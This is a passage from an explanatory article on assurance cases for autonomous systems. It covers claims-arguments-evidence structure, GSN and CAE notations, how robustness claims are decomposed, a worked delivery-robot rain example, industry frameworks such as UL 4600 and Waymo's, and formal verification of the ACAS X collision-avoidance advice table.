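# Assurance cases for autonomous systems: claims of robustness supported by simulation and proof

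## What is an assurance case, and why do autonomous systems need one?

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use in a given environment. The engineers who build the system usually write it for the people who must decide whether the system may run, such as a regulator or an independent assessor. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. According to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021), new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain need one before approval. Developers of self-driving vehicles have adopted the practice since 2020.

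A conventional standard lists the evidence that a developer must produce, such as plans, reviews and test results, but does not explain why that evidence should be enough. In an assurance case, the developer chooses the evidence and must justify the choice in a written argument. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls this explicit argument the "chief novelty" of the method. An assurance case cannot guarantee safety, since nobody can think of every circumstance a system will meet, so the aim is to give the most credible reasons possible within a finite budget.

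### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system or its environment that can be true or false and that the case must justify. Adelard, a London safety consultancy, gives the example "Unit testing is complete" in its short guide *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. Evidence is a test result, simulation result, proof, analysis or operating record that the case cites to support a claim. The argument is the reasoning for why the claim should hold if the evidence is sound. Large claims usually rest on smaller claims, called subclaims, rather than directly on evidence. Subclaims may be divided further until each is narrow enough for a test or an analysis to show whether it is true.

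Take an imaginary delivery robot that carries parcels along town pavements and must not hit anyone. A fragment of its case might have three levels:

- Top claim: the robot does not drive into pedestrians while it delivers parcels on the pavements of one town centre, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 6 km/h.
- Subclaims: the robot detects any person ahead of it from at least 3 metres away; after it detects someone, it stops within 1.2 metres; if a sensor or the computer fails, the brakes come on by themselves.
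- Evidence: for detection, street recordings and simulated runs in which people step out from behind parked vans; for stopping, a calculation and brake tests; for failures, trials in which engineers unplug parts of the robot while it is moving.

The argument has to show that these pieces fit together. At 6 km/h the robot covers 1.67 metres per second. Suppose it takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 0.5 metres before braking and another 0.7 metres (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration) while braking, and stops about 1.1 seconds after detection. A person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers 1.6 metres in that time, so together they cover 2.8 of the 3 metres. A child running at 3 metres per second would cover 3.4 metres in that time, so the robot would hit the child while still moving. The top claim is therefore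 false even though every subclaim is true, and more street recordings or brake tests would not have exposed the problem. The developer has to slow the robot down, detect people from further away, or narrow the top claim.

The pavements, daylight, dry weather and speed limit in the top claim make up the robot's operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intend it to operate. A system is robust if it continues to meet a stated requirement across a stated range of conditions, disturbances and faults. For the robot, the requirement is to avoid driving into people, and the range might include low sun, a crowd outside a school and a failed camera. A claim of robustness that leaves out the range is too vague to check.

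Evidence for such a claim comes mostly from proof, simulation and operation. A deductive proof shows that a property holds for every behaviour of a mathematical model, given stated assumptions. Simulation covers the runs that engineers chose to execute in a software version of the world. Each run produces a simulation trace, a time-stamped record of its states and actions. Operating data covers what happened to the real machine where and when it operated.

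Each kind of evidence has a characteristic weakness. The stopping calculation above is a very small proof that holds only if the brakes deliver 2 metres per second squared, and on wet leaves they may deliver half that. An overview of Rushby's work at SRI, the Californian research institute, explains that a formal proof relates one model to another, and that other parts of the case must establish that the model matches the real implementation and that the machine runs the version the engineers verified. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey of robots and other machines that combine learned software with a body, adds that simulation is limited by the fidelity of the model, while physical testing depends on how many situations the testers reach and for how long. The survey therefore treats these kinds of evidence as complementary.

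### From reactor accidents to software

Assurance cases began in the British nuclear industry after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory there in 1965. Those early cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In 1972, a government committee under Lord Robens gave the approach a wider push. It argued that whoever creates a risk should have to control it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, describes the earlier regulations as a "plethora of prescriptive rules" that struggled to keep up with new technology.

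Industrial accidents led to wider use of safety cases. In 1974 a disaster at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and soon afterwards a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin. The European Community responded with a directive requiring hazardous sites to produce a safety report. Offshore oil stayed under an older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the industry. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75% within a decade.

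That is the most striking number in the method's favour, but it is weak evidence. It comes from comparing an industry before and after a catastrophe, so it cannot separate the effect of safety cases from everything else that operators changed. Habli and colleagues looked for better evidence and found very little: interviews, literature reviews, and accounts of successful projects that they rate as hardly more than detailed anecdotes. They also point out that most other safety activities have been evaluated no better, because the benefit is so hard to measure. The use of safety cases has continued to spread regardless. After the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people, British law extended what Stroud regards as effectively a safety case to higher-risk residential buildings.

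Software also came into safety cases through nuclear reactors. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for more of its functions, including emergency shutdown. Engineers found no good way to fit a computer system into the existing style of case, and began to require an explicit argument from the evidence to the goals. For years these arguments remained long stretches of prose. In 1995 Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, of the University of York, wrote that they had invariably had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the argument.

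### Two notations and their debt to Toulmin

Diagrams were the remedy, and two kinds are now common. One is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at York developed in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, maintains its definition. The SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) calls each claim a "goal" and puts it in a rectangle. A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which describes how lower goals support a higher one, and a circle holds a "solution", which refers to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold the context (for the delivery robot, a map of the town centre), the assumptions and the justifications. A hollow diamond marks a line of argument still to be developed. Arrows run from a goal to whatever supports it and may never form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

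Adelard's notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has fewer parts than GSN, and the three main ones are in its name. Its arrows point the other way, from the support up to the claim. Rushby considers the difference in emphasis more important. CAE users tend to write at length about why each step is justified, while a GSN diagram shows the overall structure at a glance. GSN authors may also leave out the strategy when they find it obvious, and Rushby objects that readers will then fill the gap in different ways. He presents CAE as stricter on this point, though Adelard also makes the argument box optional where the audience understands the approach. The missing step in the robot example, about how fast pedestrians move, is the kind that an author may leave out because it seems too obvious. Neither notation protects against a bad argument, and SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish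 that the argument is true.

Both notations draw on a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. Toulmin thought that formal logic, which deals in certainties, neglects much of the reasoning people do in practice. In one of his examples, hardly any Swedes are Roman Catholics and Peterson is a Swede, so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. Toulmin calls the conclusion the claim and Peterson's nationality the grounds. The general rule about Swedes is the warrant, and support for that rule, such as a church census, is its backing. "Almost certainly" is the qualifier. A rebuttal is any circumstance that would undermine the inference, such as Peterson's family having come from Poland.

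In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra match evidence in CAE to Toulmin's grounds, and the argument to his warrant and backing combined. The parts of GSN correspond in much the same way. CAE and GSN leave out Toulmin's qualifier, so a reader of a typical case cannot tell which steps are conclusive and which are only persuasive.

Rushby considers Toulmin's influence unfortunate. Toulmin was thinking of contested subjects such as ethics and aesthetics, where the parties may not agree on premises. In engineering, the doubt is about the world, such as whether the brakes perform as the model assumes, and ordinary logic can handle the rest of the argument. Rushby would confine doubt to the evidence and require every step from subclaims to claim to be a strict deduction. The robot example partly supports his view, since strict deduction would have required the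 argument to address the pedestrian's speed explicitly. Rushby himself says it is an open question whether engineers can hold a large case to that standard.

### Why checklists fit learned components badly

Airliner software shows how well the older approach can work. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, sets out 71 objectives for the most critical programs. Developers refine system requirements into software requirements and then into code, and they trace each test back to the requirement it checks. Rushby knew of no serious aircraft incident traced to faulty software, although some had come from faulty requirements that the software implemented correctly. The SRI overview puts the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in that category. A control function pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, and as far as is known, its software did what the requirements specified.

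The whole scheme depends on the requirements, and nobody can write them in the form it needs for a learned component. Engineers train a neural network on labelled images because they cannot state what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixel values. The network's behaviour comes from its training data, so a reviewer has no specification to compare it with line by line. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, call perception algorithms "notoriously difficult to specify, let alone, verify".

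Researchers have proposed a substitute, pointwise robustness, that doesn't need a full specification. A classifier is robust at an input x if every input y within some small neighbourhood of x gets the same label. A tool can sometimes prove this for a given image. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that such proofs add much confidence, because the size of the neighbourhood is arbitrary and nobody can list in advance all the images around which the label ought to stay constant. Even with such a proof, someone could fool a car by covering up the stop sign.

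Open environments pose a separate difficulty for checklists. A checklist is based on past experience, so it works well when the next system and its surroundings are similar to the last, but rare situations keep arising on streets. According to a second-hand figure in the SRI overview, 26 cases in one collection of road scenarios covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while covering the other half took 5,287. A checklist of those 26 cases would therefore miss half the accidents.

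The software also changes often. A certificate applies to the version the assessors examined, but a developer may retrain a perception network many times, and each retraining can unintentionally alter other behaviour. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* stresses that evidence for one configuration does not automatically carry over to the next.

Among existing vehicle standards, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are still inadequate, such as a camera that cannot see through glare. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that the two standards are insufficient for higher levels of automation, where the system takes over the driving task. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) likewise argues that functional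 safety standards in general do not address the particular characteristics of machine-learned software.

In principle, a developer could use methods other than those prescribed by the aviation guidelines. The predecessor of DO-178C already allowed "alternative methods" if the applicant gave a rationale showing that the safety objectives were still met. Rushby explains that few found this easy because the guideline never gave a rationale for its own methods, so applicants had none to compare theirs with. DO-178C, the 2011 revision, names the assurance case as one way to present such a rationale.

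For autonomous vehicles, the assurance case has gone from being the escape clause to having a central role. UL, an American standards organisation, published the first edition of UL 4600 in 2020 for products that operate without human supervision. The third edition extended it to driverless trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) quotes the standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in a given application and environment.

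UL 4600 contains long lists that serve as prompts. Design teams must consider each item and add whatever else their vehicle and its operational design domain require. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements themselves as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". Under UL 4600, the narrower standards still serve as sources of evidence on particular hazards. Wagner and Carlan want developers to revise, review and republish the assurance case after every change that affects safety, because an outdated argument gives a false sense of security.

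A drawback of this freedom is that perhaps only the developers and one regulator will ever read a custom-made case closely, whereas committees of experts argue over a guideline for years and whole industries then try it out. This is Rushby's largest worry about the method, and he would have most developers start from templates that a wider community has already examined critically. Wagner and Carlan, whose company helped to write UL 4600 and sells advice on such cases, have published such a template. Its top claim is that the "autonomous driver" is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain. No single test can establish a claim that broad, so the developer must first break it into narrower claims.

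## How is a claim of robustness divided into claims that can be checked?

Developers can divide a broad claim such as "the autonomous driver is safe enough" by hazard, by component, by region of the operational design domain, or by stage in the system's life. Most cases mix these approaches at different levels of the argument. Whichever they use, developers must show that the smaller claims together cover the larger one, which is usually harder than writing the smaller claims.

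### Four ways to divide a claim

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a wet camera lens or a locked wheel. Dividing a claim by hazard gives one subclaim for each, stating that the system removes the hazard or keeps its effects tolerable. The list must include every hazard and account for combinations. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, point out that two hazards need three subclaims, one for each hazard alone and one for both together. Ten hazards need 1,023. That is too many to write out, so engineers have to argue that most combinations are impossible, negligible or no worse than their parts. For the delivery robot, rain and low sun might each be tolerable alone, but low sun reflecting off wet paving stones could blind the camera.

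Evidence that a list of hazards is complete tends to be indirect. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, suggest using a record that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Such a record shows that the team searched properly, but it may still have missed a hazard.

Engineers who divide a claim by component can write a contract for each component, stating what it guarantees and what it assumes about its inputs and surroundings. The contract for a robot's brakes might guarantee a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, assuming a dry pavement. The division is complete only if every assumption matches another component's guarantee or a supported claim about the environment. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, add that the claim must distribute over the parts, meaning that the whole has the property whenever each part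 has it. Being watertight does not distribute, because two watertight boxes can leak where a cable joins them. Safety doesn't either, so a case divided by component also needs claims about how the components interact.

Contracts are particularly useful when different companies build different parts. The case for an autonomous driver has to fit inside the case for the vehicle, so Wagner and Carlan want the two cases to have an interface that lists assumptions and guarantees, including the failures each side has considered. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) notes that confidence in a conclusion depends on confidence in the justification and in every premise. One badly supported contract can therefore undermine an otherwise strong case.

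A developer can also divide a claim by operating conditions, with one subclaim for dry pavements and others for light and heavy rain. Together, the subclaims must cover the whole operating domain, including transitions between conditions, because a shower can start while the robot is travelling at its dry-weather speed. The argument must also allow for conditions that nobody has listed. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), following ISO 21448, has developers reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and separately establish enough confidence about the unknown ones. It also uses a "global" criterion, a statistical measure of performance that does not distinguish between individual scenarios. This measure cannot replace the other criteria because it can hide poor performance in one condition. If a tenth of the robot's encounters with people happen in rain, an overall miss rate of 5 in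 10,000 could mean no misses in dry weather and 50 in 10,000 in rain.

A claim of robustness can be divided by life-cycle stage into claims about design, testing, release, operation and later changes. The division is complete if the stages cover every activity that could affect safety. Repairs and retraining are easy to overlook because they come after the decision to release. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a report for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, includes a template specifically for changes, with separate claims that the agreed changes are adequate, that engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate.

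### The argument steps of Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is a stricter form of the Claims-Arguments-Evidence approach, which Bloomfield and Rushby set out in their 2020 paper. In ordinary practice an author may join claims in any way that seems persuasive. Assurance 2.0 limits authors to five kinds of step, which came out of an analysis of real safety cases:

- Concretion gives part of a claim a more precise meaning. An engineer might replace "in rain" with "in rain of up to 10 mm per hour".
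- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent. A claim about the software on the robot might become a claim about the software in the test laboratory, provided that the two are identical.
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as hazards or components.
- Calculation (or proof) derives a value in a claim from other values, as a stopping distance follows from speed and deceleration.
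- Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to a test result, an analysis or another item of evidence.

A typical case uses concretion near the top, where claims are vague. Substitution then moves the argument from high-level descriptions of the system down to its implementation. Decomposition splits claims that have several parts, and evidence comes at the bottom. Bloomfield and Rushby have since added a sixth kind of step, which negates a claim and helps reviewers record and refute doubts.

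A step usually has a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the step is valid. Logically, the side-claim is another subclaim, but it justifies the step itself. For example, an engineer might replace "the brakes are safe" with "the brakes meet these requirements". In the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, the side-claim for this step is that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Outlines of a case often omit side-claims to save space, but engineers have to state and justify them in a real application.

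Side-claims are the main tool for making a step deductive. In a deductive step, the parent claim must be true if the subclaims and the side-claim are true. In an inductive step, the parent claim could still be false even though they support it. The 2020 paper gives the example of a test campaign with subclaims that the procedure is sound, that the method of judging test outcomes is sound, and that the tested software is the actual software. Together these suggest that the testing is sound, but something else might have gone wrong. The author can make the step deductive by adding a side-claim that these are the only threats to soundness, but that side-claim needs its own evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby would let authors use a side-claim that amounts to "something missing here" as a reminder of the gap while a case is in development.

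Nobody can prove that a list of threats is complete, so a deductive step that relies on a side-claim of completeness is no more certain than the inductive step it replaced. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both the premises and the conclusion are "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain. But the side-claim makes the doubtful assumption explicit, so a reviewer can challenge it. Many authors still don't state such side-claims, and Wagner and Carlan describe the arguments in safety cases as usually inductive.

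Assurance 2.0 connects evidence to the case in two steps. The lower step supports a claim about what the engineers measured, and the upper step uses that claim to support one that is useful to the case. The upper step can fail even when the measurements are correct. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning aircraft and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. Every aircraft in the sample had survived, so the counts showed where an aircraft could be hit and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the areas with fewer holes rather than the fuselage. An operator who keeps delivery robots indoors during storms would make the same mistake by citing their clean record in lighter rain as evidence that they are safe in all rain.

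Standard arguments for common topics, which Assurance 2.0 calls "theories", could reduce the risk of such mistakes. A theory of software testing, for instance, would explain what a given level of test coverage can establish and under what conditions. Specialists would review it once for use in many assurance cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, want standards bodies to publish theories instead of guidelines. That would partly answer Rushby's worry that too few people read a custom-made argument closely.

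*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* mainly addresses conventional computer systems, such as flight controls, and its method requires near-complete understanding of how the system works. This limits the method for autonomous systems, because engineers do not have that understanding of a neural network that recognises pedestrians. They can still use the steps to place the network within a larger argument, but the claim about the network itself will rest mostly on measurements of its performance.

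### A worked example: the delivery robot in rain

The claim "the delivery robot is robust to rain" still does not say what range of rain it covers or what requirement the robot must meet. Suppose the robot once failed to stop for a running child, and the developer has since fitted longer-range sensors. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and a real operator would need a far lower failure rate.

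After concretion, the claim might be that the robot stops before it touches a person who approaches at up to 3 metres per second from at least 5 metres away, with no more than 1 failure in 1,000 such encounters. The claim applies in daylight, in rain of up to 10 mm per hour and on pavements still wet afterwards. It does not cover someone who steps out from a doorway 2 metres ahead, so that case needs a separate claim.

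The developer then divides the claim by component. One component is a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether an assumption or safety condition still holds, and can trigger a fallback.

| Component | Claim and threshold | Failures allowed per 10,000 encounters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Reports a person within 0.2 seconds of their coming within 5 metres | 5 | Street recordings with simulated rain added, and trials under sprinklers |
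| Planning | Orders full braking within 0.1 seconds of that report, and keeps to 1 metre per second while the monitor reports "wet" | 1 | Proof about the planner's logic, and timing measurements on the robot's computer |
| Braking | Slows the robot by at least 1 metre per second squared on wet surfaces | 2 | Brake tests on soaked paving, metal covers and leaves |
| Monitoring | Reports "wet" in time for the robot to slow down before the pavement becomes slippery, and until it is dry; halts the robot if rain exceeds 10 mm per hour | 2 | Trials against a rain gauge and a surface probe, then operating data |

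A calculation shows that the thresholds are consistent. At 1 metre per second, the robot covers 0.3 metres during the 0.3 seconds that sensing and planning may take. Braking at 1 metre per second squared then takes 1 second and another 0.5 metres. In those 1.3 seconds, a person running at 3 metres per second covers 3.9 metres. The robot and the person together cover 4.7 of the 5 metres, which leaves 0.3 metres.

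If all four components meet their thresholds in an encounter, the robot stops in time, so it fails to do so only if at least one misses its threshold. The chance of that is at most the sum of the four components' failure rates, which is 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000. This limit holds even if the failures tend to happen together, because the sum then counts some encounters more than once. But the developer must measure all four rates on encounters in the rain, because a figure for all weathers would hide the difficult cases.

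The top claim follows deductively from the four component claims and this side-claim: *In any encounter within the stated range, the robot can fail to stop in time only if a component misses its threshold, and every condition that a component relies on is either guaranteed by another component or included in the range.* The stopping calculation supports part of the side-claim, and the rest needs a hazard analysis and a comparison of the components' contracts.

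### Three ways the division fails

The list of hazards may be incomplete. Engineers who ask only what water does to each component would miss hazards that arise because rain also changes what people do. For example, people put up umbrellas, which hide the head and shoulders that the detector may depend on to recognise a person. The engineers made their test data by adding simulated rain to street recordings, and if they recorded those streets on dry days, hardly anyone in them has an umbrella. The detector could then stay below 5 misses in 10,000 in the tests and miss far more people on the street.

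A component may also rely on an assumption that no other component guarantees. Suppose the monitoring team uses a drop sensor and guarantees a report of "wet" only while rain is falling. When the shower ends, the monitor stops reporting "wet" and the planner goes back to the usual 6 km/h, but the pavement is still slippery. The robot now needs about 2 seconds and 1.9 metres to stop, and a child running towards it covers 5.9 metres in that time. They therefore need 7.8 metres between them but have only 5, even though every component has met its contract. A reviewer who compared the contracts would notice that the planner relies on a report of wet pavement, while the monitor guarantees only a report of falling rain.

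Components that seem to back each other up may fail for the same reason. Suppose that the sensing figure comes from combining a camera that misses 2% of people in rain with a laser scanner that misses 2.5%. If the misses are independent, both devices miss the same person in 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.0005 of encounters, which is the permitted 5 in 10,000. But if both look out through the same window, a film of water on it can block both. In the worst case, the scanner misses everyone the camera misses, and the combined rate is 2%, or 200 in 10,000. Failure rates can be multiplied like this only if the failures are independent. The calculation for the four components didn't need that assumption because it added the rates. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar warning about combining different kinds of evidence for one claim, and make independence part of what the side-claim must establish.

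### How published frameworks divide the claim

The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework, a template published by Wagner and Carlan, has three main branches. Two correspond to stages of the life cycle. "Engineer It Right" covers design and testing, and "Operate It Right" covers what happens on the road. The third, "Live It Right", concerns the organisations that build and operate the vehicle, including their safety culture.

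Developers divide the case by hazard lower down, in the engineering branch. For each hazard, they draw a quantitative fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of causes that could produce the hazard, with an expected rate for each cause. The operating branch then rests on the claims that restrictions such as keeping away from school zones are in force and that the causes occur on the road about as often as expected in the fault trees. Developers also attach safety performance indicators to claims throughout the case to detect when a claim may have become false. For the robot, a useful indicator would be how often the camera loses track of people in rain, because it could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

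According to Wagner and Carlan, Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, divides the claim into five: the vehicle is proficient in normal operation, it is fail-safe, it is resilient to foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, the company continuously evaluates and improves the vehicle and its safety processes, and the enterprise is trustworthy. Aurora acquired the framework along with Uber's self-driving unit, which Wagner and Carlan credit with the first safety case for self-driving cars. They map the first three claims to their engineering branch and the other two to operation and organisation. The mapping is plausible, but Aurora separates ordinary driving from failures and misuse, while their template groups them together. In the rain example, braking on wet paving would come under proficiency and a flooded sensor under fail-safety. A case divided this way needs particular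 care with situations that belong to both, such as a sensor that deteriorates gradually in a downpour.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), guidance from the University of York, combines a process with patterns for arguing that a learned component meets the safety requirements its designers have allocated to it. A developer could use it for the robot's pedestrian detector once someone had set the requirements of 5 metres and 0.2 seconds. An AMLAS argument would not show that 5 metres is far enough, because that depends on the whole system and its surroundings. York covers these in companion guidance called SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments).

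Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, makes the absence of unreasonable risk its top claim, where unreasonable means unacceptable by society's current standards. Waymo (2023) divides the hazards into architectural ones, which arise in the vehicle, its sensors and its computers; behavioural ones, which arise in how it drives; and in-service operational ones, which arise in services such as remote assistance and maintenance. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains how the company's documents fit together. Its Safety Framework, public since 2020, describes its methods and governance. Waymo uses the safety case to document and challenge that framework, and data from deployed cars to check whether the predictions came true.

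The Safety Framework identified activities such as scenario-based testing and public road testing. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, all of them at Waymo, turn these into twelve criteria for approving a release. Six concern driving behaviour:

- performance in simulated conflicts that other road users start;
- predicted collision rates, compared with those of human drivers;
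- improper stops and strandings;
- compliance with the rules of the road;
- behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people;
- situations with a high potential for injury.

The other six are system safety analysis, cybersecurity, verification against requirements, handling of software bugs, management of known risks, and field monitoring.

The rain example needs the criterion on improper stops, because a robot that stopped when it began to rain and stayed there would satisfy every claim in the table while blocking the pavement for people with pushchairs or wheelchairs. Waymo sets target rates for stops, slowings and strandings, and counts their estimated contribution to collisions.

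These criteria overlap on purpose, whereas an Assurance 2.0 decomposition might partition the top claim, because Favarò and colleagues hold that no single method can cover every source of risk with enough confidence. They also consider it unachievable at present to combine the criteria into one number for a system this complex. Instead, a specialist reports on each method, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. No criterion formally outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. In Assurance 2.0 terms, the joining step is inductive, which is consistent with their statement that the criteria are not meant to be sufficient on their own. Overlapping methods can catch a hazard that one of them misses, but an outsider has no explicit side-claim to test and must rely on the judgement of those involved.

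The board also decides how to release the software. It can introduce it gradually, cap the fleet's mileage, and distribute that mileage between cities. Favarò and colleagues use rain to explain why the distribution matters. A given intensity of rainfall may be within the operational design domain everywhere, but one city may get more of it than another, so the same software carries a different risk in each. The robot's developer could likewise start in the drier of two towns.

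The paper contains no numerical targets, so outsiders can see what Waymo checks before a release but not how good each result has to be. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree first on which measures to use, and then on minimum benchmarks.

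## What does a deductive proof establish about a physical machine?

In the rain example, part of the evidence for the robot's planner was a proof about its logic. Such a proof can cover infinitely many situations, which testing cannot, but the proof's value depends on how well its model matches the machine. The proofs about ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, show how much a proof can cover and how many assumptions it relies on.

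### Proving when advice to a pilot is safe

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X for large aircraft to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed, but never to turn.

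The advice comes from a table of scores that the designers computed in advance. A near collision counts heavily against an action. An alert counts slightly against it, because pilots will not accept a system that interrupts them constantly. The table defines more than 29 million regions in a five-dimensional space. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) considered a direct proof about the table intractable, so they separately worked out where each piece of advice is safe, proved that result, and compared the table with it.

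Their model is a hybrid system, meaning that it combines sudden changes, such as new advice, with continuous motion. The theorem has this form:

*the intruder starts in the safe region → [ (advise; fly)\* ] there is no near collision*

The arrow means "if ... then". The square brackets mean that the final statement is true after every possible run of the program inside them, and the star means that the program may repeat any number of times. In the "advise" step, the system keeps its current advice or switches to any other advice that passes a safety condition. In the "fly" step, the pilot chooses any vertical acceleration *a* that complies with the advice, and the aircraft move according to three equations:

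*r*′ = −*c*, *h*′ = −*v*, *v*′ = *a*

Here *r* is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, *c* is the speed at which that distance shrinks, *h* is the intruder's height above the pilot's own aircraft, and *v* is the vertical speed of the pilot's aircraft relative to the intruder. The flying step can last any length of time, so a statement that is true after every run must also be true throughout the flight, as Prebet and Platzer (2026) explain in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*.

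The safety condition for a climb depends on the slowest climb that complies. In the simplest version, the pilot responds immediately, accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g* (the acceleration due to gravity) until reaching the advised speed, and then holds it. The intruder is in the safe region if, at every future moment, it is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below this slowest path. A pilot who climbs faster will be higher still, so checking this one path covers every compliant climb.

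The proof depends on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true each time the program repeats. Here the invariant is that the intruder is in the safe region for the current advice. The proof assumes this is true at the start. It stays true during flight because a pilot who complies never drops below the slowest path. It stays true when the advice changes because the system may switch only to advice whose safe region contains the intruder. The condition covers the present moment as well as the future, so no near collision can happen while it holds. By induction, none ever happens, however long the encounter lasts and however often the advice changes. Jeannin and colleagues checked the proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems.

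The size of the safe region depends heavily on the model's assumptions about the pilot. Suppose two aircraft fly level and head-on at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second, and ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. If the pilot responds immediately, the aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, so the advice is safe if the intruder is at least 4,900 feet away. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before responding, the required distance grows to 8,900 feet. If the pilot instead pushes the nose down during those 5 seconds, accelerating downward at half of *g*, it grows to about 36,000 feet.

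The full version of the theorem allows for such delays. Its main assumptions are:

- The closing speed and the intruder's vertical speed stay constant.
- The pilot starts to comply within a fixed delay, which the ACAS X design sets at 5 seconds for initial advice and 3 seconds for strengthened advice.
- The pilot then accelerates at no less than a quarter of *g*, or a third of *g* for strengthened advice.
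- Before complying, the pilot accelerates up or down at no more than a set limit, usually half of *g*.

Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions on how the aircraft move weaken the guarantee.

### Comparing the theorem with the real table

The theorem applies to ACAS X only where the table gives advice that the theorem covers. Jeannin and colleagues checked this at the 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advice for which the table stores scores. The check took about eight days on a 480-core cluster. They counted a combination as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety condition but other advice would have passed.

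Jeannin and colleagues first checked about 196 billion combinations in which ACAS X had not yet given any advice, and found around 15 billion counterexamples, or 8%. But the condition they checked required each piece of advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. The designers objected that this was too strict, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a theorem about advice that is "safeable", meaning that it is safe already or that later advice can still make it safe. Under that condition, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, or at most 0.14% of the 648 billion combinations.

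These percentages are not probabilities of collision, because the table contains many encounters that almost never happen and the count gives them the same weight as common ones. The safety conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so advice that fails them may still be safe. But the comparison also found between 11 and 14 billion combinations in which no available advice passed the safeable condition. These are not counted as counterexamples, so a low count of counterexamples does not mean that all the remaining combinations are safe.

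Individual counterexamples were more useful to the designers than the totals. In one, the intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at 1,980 feet per minute. They close at 200 feet per second. If both carry on, the climbing aircraft passes about 560 feet above the intruder 20 seconds later. But the table's advice is not to climb. A pilot who levels off immediately ends up only about 30 feet below the intruder as they pass, unless later advice corrects the mistake.

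In another counterexample, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and 1,500 feet ahead, and the table advises the pilot to maintain the descent. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, and 7 seconds pass before any new advice takes effect, even the strongest advice to descend comes too late to avoid a near collision. Initial advice to climb would have avoided it.

The ACAS X team had independently found the first kind of behaviour in simulation and was already correcting it. The proof let the researchers check a condition at every stored point, rather than only in a sample of simulated encounters, but they call the comparison a thorough test of the table and not a verification. It did not cover how ACAS X interpolates between stored points in flight, or the errors in its sensors' estimates of where the aircraft are.

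### An intruder that manoeuvres

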